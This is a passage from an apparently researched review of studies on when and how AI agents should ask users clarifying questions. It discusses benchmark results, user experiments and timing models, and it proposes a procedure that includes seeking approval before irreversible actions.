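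*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses disagreement between models, but only to create training data. It had five models answer each request and marked the request as unclear if the semantic entropy of the answers was at least 0.45. A single dissenting answer is enough, since a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.50. Another model judged whether the request itself lacked information, and a further model decided the cases where the two methods disagreed. The trained CLAIM model takes only the request as input and needs one call.

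| Test set | CLAIM: accuracy | CLAIM: F1 | Untrained Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Untrained Qwen3-8B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 82% | 85% | 56% | 67% |
| IN3 | 87% | 93% | 83% | 90% |
| CLAMBER | 65% | 68% | 53% | 58% |

The high scores on IN3 are less impressive because most of its tasks seem to be vague. The published percentages are consistent with 95 vague tasks out of 108, and an agent that always asked would then get 88% accuracy and an F1 of 94%. CLAMBER is a harder test of whether a model can tell clear requests from unclear ones, and CLAIM made the wrong decision on it about a third of the time.

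Training on disagreement alone worked poorly, probably because models also disagree about clear but difficult questions. On CLAMBER, a version trained only on disagreement was right 49% of the time, and one trained only on judgements of the request was right 51% of the time. Combining the two raised accuracy to 62%, and a final round of reinforcement learning raised it to 65%.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used the results of programming tasks to decide which questions to reward. They removed information from bug reports and feature requests and compared an agent's success rates. Missing error information was most strongly associated with failure, followed by missing details about how to implement the change, though the estimates are uncertain and their confidence intervals overlap. A description of the expected behavior mattered less than either.

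CLARITI is a model with 8 billion parameters, trained to ask questions before the agent starts work. Its reward gives equal weight to whether a question is unanswered by the report, specific to the issue, answerable by the user, and about an important kind of information. In the tests, GPT-5 played the user and had access to the original report.

| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
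|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5 with about the same success. Of its questions, 26% were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. But only about 37% of each model's questions had an answer in the original report, so the simulated user could answer only about one of CLARITI's three questions. A real user might know more or less than the report contains.

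When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than when it asked nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with unhelpful material. They may be right, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, so the training may have changed something else as well.

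CLAIM and CLARITI both use only the request to decide whether to ask. They can prevent a wasted attempt when the gap is obvious at the start, but an empty query result would not prompt either one to ask the manager a question. Deng and colleagues' clarifier could ask at that point because it receives each tool result. A developer can combine the two approaches by checking once before the work starts and again after a surprising result.

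### What a question costs the user

It is easy to put the burden of asking into the rule as 3 minutes, but hard to measure it. People seem to weigh it only roughly. In one of two experiments, Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 125 people to imagine situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When the list was long and the customer's taste unknown, participants often chose to ask what the customer wanted. When the list was short, uncertainty about the customer's taste made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they more often named every drink, since doing so took little effort.

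The other experiment used instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. A mistake meant opening the wrong cabinet in some scenarios and breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer in others. Participants rated how likely they were to ask on a scale from 0 to 100. Having two options instead of one raised the rating by about 20 points, but a third option made no further difference. Making the possible mistake more serious raised the rating by only about 4.5 points.

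These people were sensitive to stakes, but much less than the rule would imply for a sledgehammer. They may have asked whenever they had any real doubt, because asking a friend takes almost no effort. The scenarios were imaginary, and Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't vary how much effort asking took. The results are therefore better evidence of how people decide than of how often an agent should interrupt them.

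A question can also have a drawback that the user doesn't notice. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people evaluate an assistant's advice on everyday choices such as renting an apartment or buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the original request. One was for a lock with two-week delivery, although the user needed it installed within a week.

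| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Some of this extra acceptance was reasonable. The assistant tailored its advice to people's answers, while those who answered no questions got randomly chosen options, which they had more reason to reject. But people who answered questions were also more likely to miss mistakes in the parts they had been asked about. 60% accepted a recommendation with a mistake in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. They pointed out the mistake in 23% of cases when it was in a part they had been asked about, and in 37% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question leaves people feeling understood,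 so they check less.

This reduces the value of asking. If people accept 39% of wrong answers when the assistant hasn't asked a question and 52% when it has, asking must reduce the assistant's errors by a quarter to keep the number of accepted errors the same (0.75 × 52% = 39%). Suppose a question lowers the error rate from 40% to 20%. Accepted errors then fall from 15.6% to 10.4% of all answers, which is a drop of a third, although the error rate has halved. If the question lowers the error rate only to 35%, accepted errors rise to 18.2%.

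The percentages come from small online decisions with planted mistakes, and people may check more carefully when their own money is at stake. Still, an assistant that has asked a question could list the original requirements next to its answer and show how it met each one. This would direct the user's attention back to the parts the question didn't cover.

### What developers tell their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, tells a model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". In its example of a misunderstanding, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. This guidance makes the consequences of a wrong assumption part of the decision, but the model still has to judge when a question is appropriate.

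OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update with a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* list another in October with clearer guidance on human intent and oversight. Anthropic's developer documentation covers user input while an agent is working. Zheng and colleagues cite this documentation and OpenAI's as evidence that assistants increasingly ask questions before they answer.

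An agent can sometimes avoid a question by choosing a safer action, as in the desktop example. If the user would lose 200 minutes when the wrong files are deleted, even a 5% chance of a misunderstanding means an average loss of 10 minutes, so a 3-minute question is worthwhile. If the agent instead moves the files to a folder, and the user can restore them in 2 minutes, the same chance of a misunderstanding means an average loss of 6 seconds. The agent can then act without asking and tell the user where the files are.

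## When in a long task to ask

An agent that waits before asking may find the answer in a file or learn enough to ask a better question. But if it works on a wrong assumption in the meantime, it has more to redo when the answer arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before realising that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Asking at the second step would have saved that work.

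### Why an answer loses value

Gulati and colleagues express the cost of waiting as an upper limit on what an answer is worth. Let *V*(0) be the gain in the chance of success from knowing the missing fact at the start, *V*(*t*) the gain from learning it after *t* actions, and *C*(*t*) the share of those actions that depended on it. Then

*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

Suppose that knowing which quarters the user meant would raise the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, so *V*(0) is the difference, 0.4. The agent spends six of its first ten actions reading files it needs either way and the other four working on the table. *C* is then 0.4, and the answer can add at most 0.24 to the chance of success. After 20 actions, 14 of them on the table, *C* is 0.7 and the limit has fallen to 0.12.

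The limit assumes that an agent can't undo its work, which is often false. Taken literally, it also implies that an answer is worthless as soon as an action depends on the missing fact, even if starting again would take seconds. Gulati and colleagues didn't measure *C*, so the formula is more useful for explaining why answers lose value than for calculating how much they lose. It does usefully distinguish reading files the agent needs anyway, which doesn't reduce the value of an answer, from building on a guess, which does.

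They expected the loss from asking late to depend on what is missing. A goal affects almost every later step, so the value of asking about it should fall quickly as the task goes on. A missing data source affects only the steps that use the data, and the agent may find the source by itself. A missing rule can go unnoticed until the agent has broken it, and fixing the result can cause new errors. In one task, agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands, and some introduced rounding errors when they rescaled the earlier figures.

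### LHAW, the source of the tasks

The tasks come from LHAW, short for Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows, in which Pu and colleagues turned complete tasks into 285 incomplete ones. The originals belong to three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, where agents use tools such as search engines and databases; TheAgentCompany, a simulated office; and SWE-Bench Pro, which covers programming. A language model splits each request into pieces of information and rates how much the task depends on each piece and how easily an agent could guess it. It then removes one or two pieces, which can be of four kinds:

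- A *goal* is what the agent should produce, such as a file in a certain format.
- A *constraint* is a rule or limit, such as a date range.
- An *input* is the place where the agent should get its data.
- *Context* is background knowledge, such as which team "the team" means.

The released tasks leave the information out. Pu and colleagues also tried replacing it with vague words, such as "the file", which made the tasks harder for agents. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 30% of the versions with deleted information and 19% of those with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases lead agents to guess confidently, while obvious gaps prompt them to ask. Real requests are often vague in this way, so the released tasks may make gaps seem easier to notice than they are in practice.

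### Supplying the answer at different times

Gulati and colleagues used 84 of the incomplete tasks: 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro. They ran GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas only. Each model attempted its tasks with the complete request, with the incomplete request and no answer, and with the missing fact supplied 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. With three attempts per condition, there were 6,048 runs in total.

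The agents could not ask questions. Instead, a message written as if from the user supplied the missing fact at a chosen point, for example "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The experiment therefore measures how much an answer helps at each point, regardless of whether the agent would have noticed that the fact was missing. Each point is given as a percentage of the number of actions the model needed when it had the complete request. On MCP-Atlas, this number was 6–20, so "10%" nearly always means right after the first action.

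The table shows the share of cases, each one model on one task, that the model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Benchmark and missing information | Complete request | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 18 |
| MCP-Atlas: input | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 28 |
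| MCP-Atlas: constraint | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 23 |
| MCP-Atlas: context | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 5 |
| TheAgentCompany: goal | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 65 |
| TheAgentCompany: input | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 50 |
| TheAgentCompany: constraint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 21 |
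| SWE-Bench Pro: input | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 24 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 31 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: context | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 12 |

The timing of an answer had the clearest effect on MCP-Atlas tasks with missing goals. An answer right after the first action brought success to 0.78, almost as high as with the complete request. When the answer came 70% or 90% of the way through the task, success was only 0.39, about the same as with no answer. For missing inputs, success fell from 0.46 with an early answer to 0.25 with a very late one, below the 0.33 with no answer.

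An agent that notices a gap late in a task may still have good reason to ask. Gulati and colleagues write in their abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking, but their own figures contradict this. Of the 22 results for answers given 70% or 90% of the way through the task, 12 are higher than the result with no answer, four are equal and six are lower. All eight on SWE-Bench Pro are higher. For example, a constraint supplied at 90% gave 0.68, compared with 0.56 with no answer. The drop for inputs on MCP-Atlas at 90% is about two cases out of 28.

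The figures also give little support to the conclusion that answers about inputs keep their value longer than answers about goals. On MCP-Atlas, both kinds lost about three-quarters of their benefit between 10% and 30%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the benefit of answers about inputs fell more, from 0.37 at 10% to 0.12 at 90%, while the benefit of answers about goals fell from 0.40 to 0.25.

Late answers may have helped more on SWE-Bench Pro because an agent can edit its patch until it submits. The method also somewhat reduces the measured differences between early and late answers. On some tasks, the model needed only one action when given the complete request, so all five answers arrived at the same point.

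The samples are small. The fall for missing goals on MCP-Atlas, for example, is from 14 solved cases to seven. Some of the tests could not have shown an effect, because models rarely solved the MCP-Atlas tasks with a missing constraint even when they had the complete request. In Pu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 solved every complete MCP-Atlas task at least once in three attempts, so the setup or grading must have differed. Some of the supplied answers were also hard to understand. One message about constraints ended with "Also, 0.50", with no explanation of the number.

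Gulati and colleagues found that answers had a statistically significant benefit only when they concerned goals or constraints, supplied a fact essential to the task, and came no later than 30% of the way through. They also report that early answers helped the models on largely the same tasks. But this overlap was greatest on TheAgentCompany, where the models failed most of the tasks, and it could also be explained by the same tasks being hard for all of them.

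An agent that gets an answer late wastes work, even if the answer still lets it complete the task. Gulati and colleagues counted the actions taken before the answer that did not appear in runs with the complete request. On TheAgentCompany, these made up none of the earlier actions when the answer came 10% of the way through the task, and 22% when it came 90% of the way through. Between the same two points, the share rose from 38% to 53% on MCP-Atlas, and the number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, since an agent that searches a database for the right table may learn something useful along the way.

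### When agents choose to ask

In another 300 sessions, 100 per model, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask while working on incomplete versions of seven tasks from TheAgentCompany. The table compares the results with those of Pu and colleagues, who used more tasks from the same benchmark and also used the two other benchmarks.

| Model | Asked, Gulati and colleagues | Average point of first question | Asked, Pu and colleagues: TheAgentCompany | MCP-Atlas | SWE-Bench Pro |
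|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% | 87% | 97% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% | 79% | 73% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | none | 32% | 50% | 0% |

In both experiments, the instructions warned the model that the task might be missing critical information and told it to ask for it. Asking rates still differed greatly between the two experiments and between benchmarks, so a developer can't treat a published rate as a fixed property of a model. Every task was missing something. If the agent couldn't infer it, GPT-5.2 asked too little by asking in half the sessions, although Gulati and colleagues describe it as asking too much.

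Almost three-quarters of the first questions came between 25% and 50% of the way through. These sessions used TheAgentCompany, where supplying a missing goal made no clear difference at any point. If the MCP-Atlas results apply here, though, the questions look late for a missing goal. GPT-5.2 asked more often and slightly earlier than Claude, but it solved the task in only 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude.

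Pu and colleagues had a language model check agents' questions for faults. In trials where an agent asked, the model flagged poor timing in only 0–4% and questions that targeted the wrong gap in 35–47%. A model reading a transcript may overlook a late question, but these results suggest that better timing alone would not fix most poor questions.

How often an agent asks also depends on how its instructions describe the user. In 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the instructions described the user as waiting to answer, and 124 when they described the user as a busy executive. Being able to ask raised its average score for partial progress by 26 points in the first case and 17 in the second. A developer can reduce interruptions by describing the user as busy, but the agent will complete less of the work.

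### Asking before building

Newer evidence favors asking most questions before the main work begins. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 software projects from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. In one version of the experiment, the agent could read the supplied files and question a simulated client, but had to finish asking before it wrote any code. In the other, it could ask questions and write code in any order.

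| Model | No questions | Ask, then code | Ask and code in any order | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

The percentages are the share of projects that passed every test. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 30 projects only when it asked first, and seven only when it could mix the two. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the numbers were 29 and three.

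Li and colleagues suggest that agents that ask while coding confuse old assumptions with new requirements. These agents may also have learned less from the client. When tested on what the client wanted, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 72% after asking first and 59% after mixing questions with coding, and GLM-5.3 Flash scored 73% and 51%. The experiment therefore isolates timing less cleanly than one that supplies the same answer at different points. But it does test the effect of making an agent finish a round of questions before it starts building, which a developer can control.

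One round of questions may not be enough. Across nine models, the agents stopped asking after getting full details of only 34–54% of the hidden requirements on average. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. An agent could ask a full round of questions first and still be allowed to ask more while coding, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

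### Questions in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides data from 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving a message and stopping.

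Claude most often stopped on its own to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%) and to ask for approval before an action (11%). People most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Claude could perhaps have asked for some of that information earlier.

The data suggest that the timing of a question matters most in a small share of the work. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a wrong assumption usually had little time to affect later steps before Claude stopped. By January 2026, however, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes. The data don't show how far into a task each question came or whether it was necessary, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

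Public logs could show more about the timing of questions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 20,574 real sessions, 5,785 of them from the *SWE-chat* (2026) dataset. The logs contain the users' messages and the agents' replies and actions, so researchers could see at what point in a task each question came.

### Working while waiting for an answer

An agent can sometimes keep working after it asks a question. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model an agent that can search for a missing fact, ask a person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. They find that an agent with other work to do may do best to ask immediately, while one that can't proceed without the answer may do best to search first.

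Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each period of delay, 1 for sending a question, 1 for the person's time to answer, and 0.1 for a search. The person is available in half of all periods, and one search has a 50% chance of finding the fact. If the agent asks first and the person is unavailable, it searches in the meantime and withdraws the question if it finds the fact. An agent with nothing else to do loses 3.1 points on average by searching first and 3.3 by asking first. With one period of other work left, asking first is slightly better, at 3.55 points lost compared with 3.60, because the agent can work while the person answers.

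The differences are small in this example, and the model assumes that the agent knows all these probabilities and that every answer is correct. The example supports letting agents work while they wait, but it doesn't measure how much time this saves. Wang and colleagues also show that when several agents share one person, the best question to answer first depends on what all the agents need, so a developer can't rank questions by looking at each agent separately.

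### A procedure for timing questions

An agent can explore first and still ask early if "early" means before it builds on a guess. The agents in *SWE-Clar* did both when they read the files, asked the client and then started coding. Exploration also reveals gaps that aren't apparent from the request, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 in HiL-Bench. An agent that asks only at the start will therefore miss some of them.

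The table turns this into a procedure. None of these experiments tested the whole procedure, so the last column shows which parts are based on measurements and which are inferred from other evidence.

| Situation | What the agent should do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The request leaves the goal unclear | Ask before doing work that depends on it | Measured on MCP-Atlas in a small sample, and supported by *SWE-Clar* |
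| The request doesn't identify a file, table or other source | Search briefly, then ask before building on a guess | Inferred: agents can often find inputs, but these experiments didn't compare searching first with asking first |
| A rule or limit is missing | Ask as soon as the gap is noticeable | Measured on SWE-Bench Pro, where the benefit fell gradually |
| The agent is waiting for an answer | Continue with work the answer can't change | Inferred from a mathematical model |
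| The agent notices a gap late | Ask if it can still revise the work and the expected gain justifies the interruption | Late answers helped on SWE-Bench Pro, but mostly not on the other benchmarks |
| The next step can't be undone | State the remaining assumptions and wait for approval | Inferred from the cost of a mistake |

Asking before irreversible steps probably wouldn't interrupt people often. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions through its public API are irreversible ones, such as sending an email to a customer. The share could be much higher for an agent whose main job is to send emails or make payments.

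Suppose a manager writes, "Put together something on active customers last quarter and email it to the board." The agent can't tell whether "something" means a one-page summary or a full list, so it asks immediately. While it waits, it finds the customer tables and looks for a definition of "active". If it finds two, it asks which to use before calculating anything. Once the report is ready, it shows the manager the figures, the definition it used and the recipient list, and sends the email only after the manager approves.
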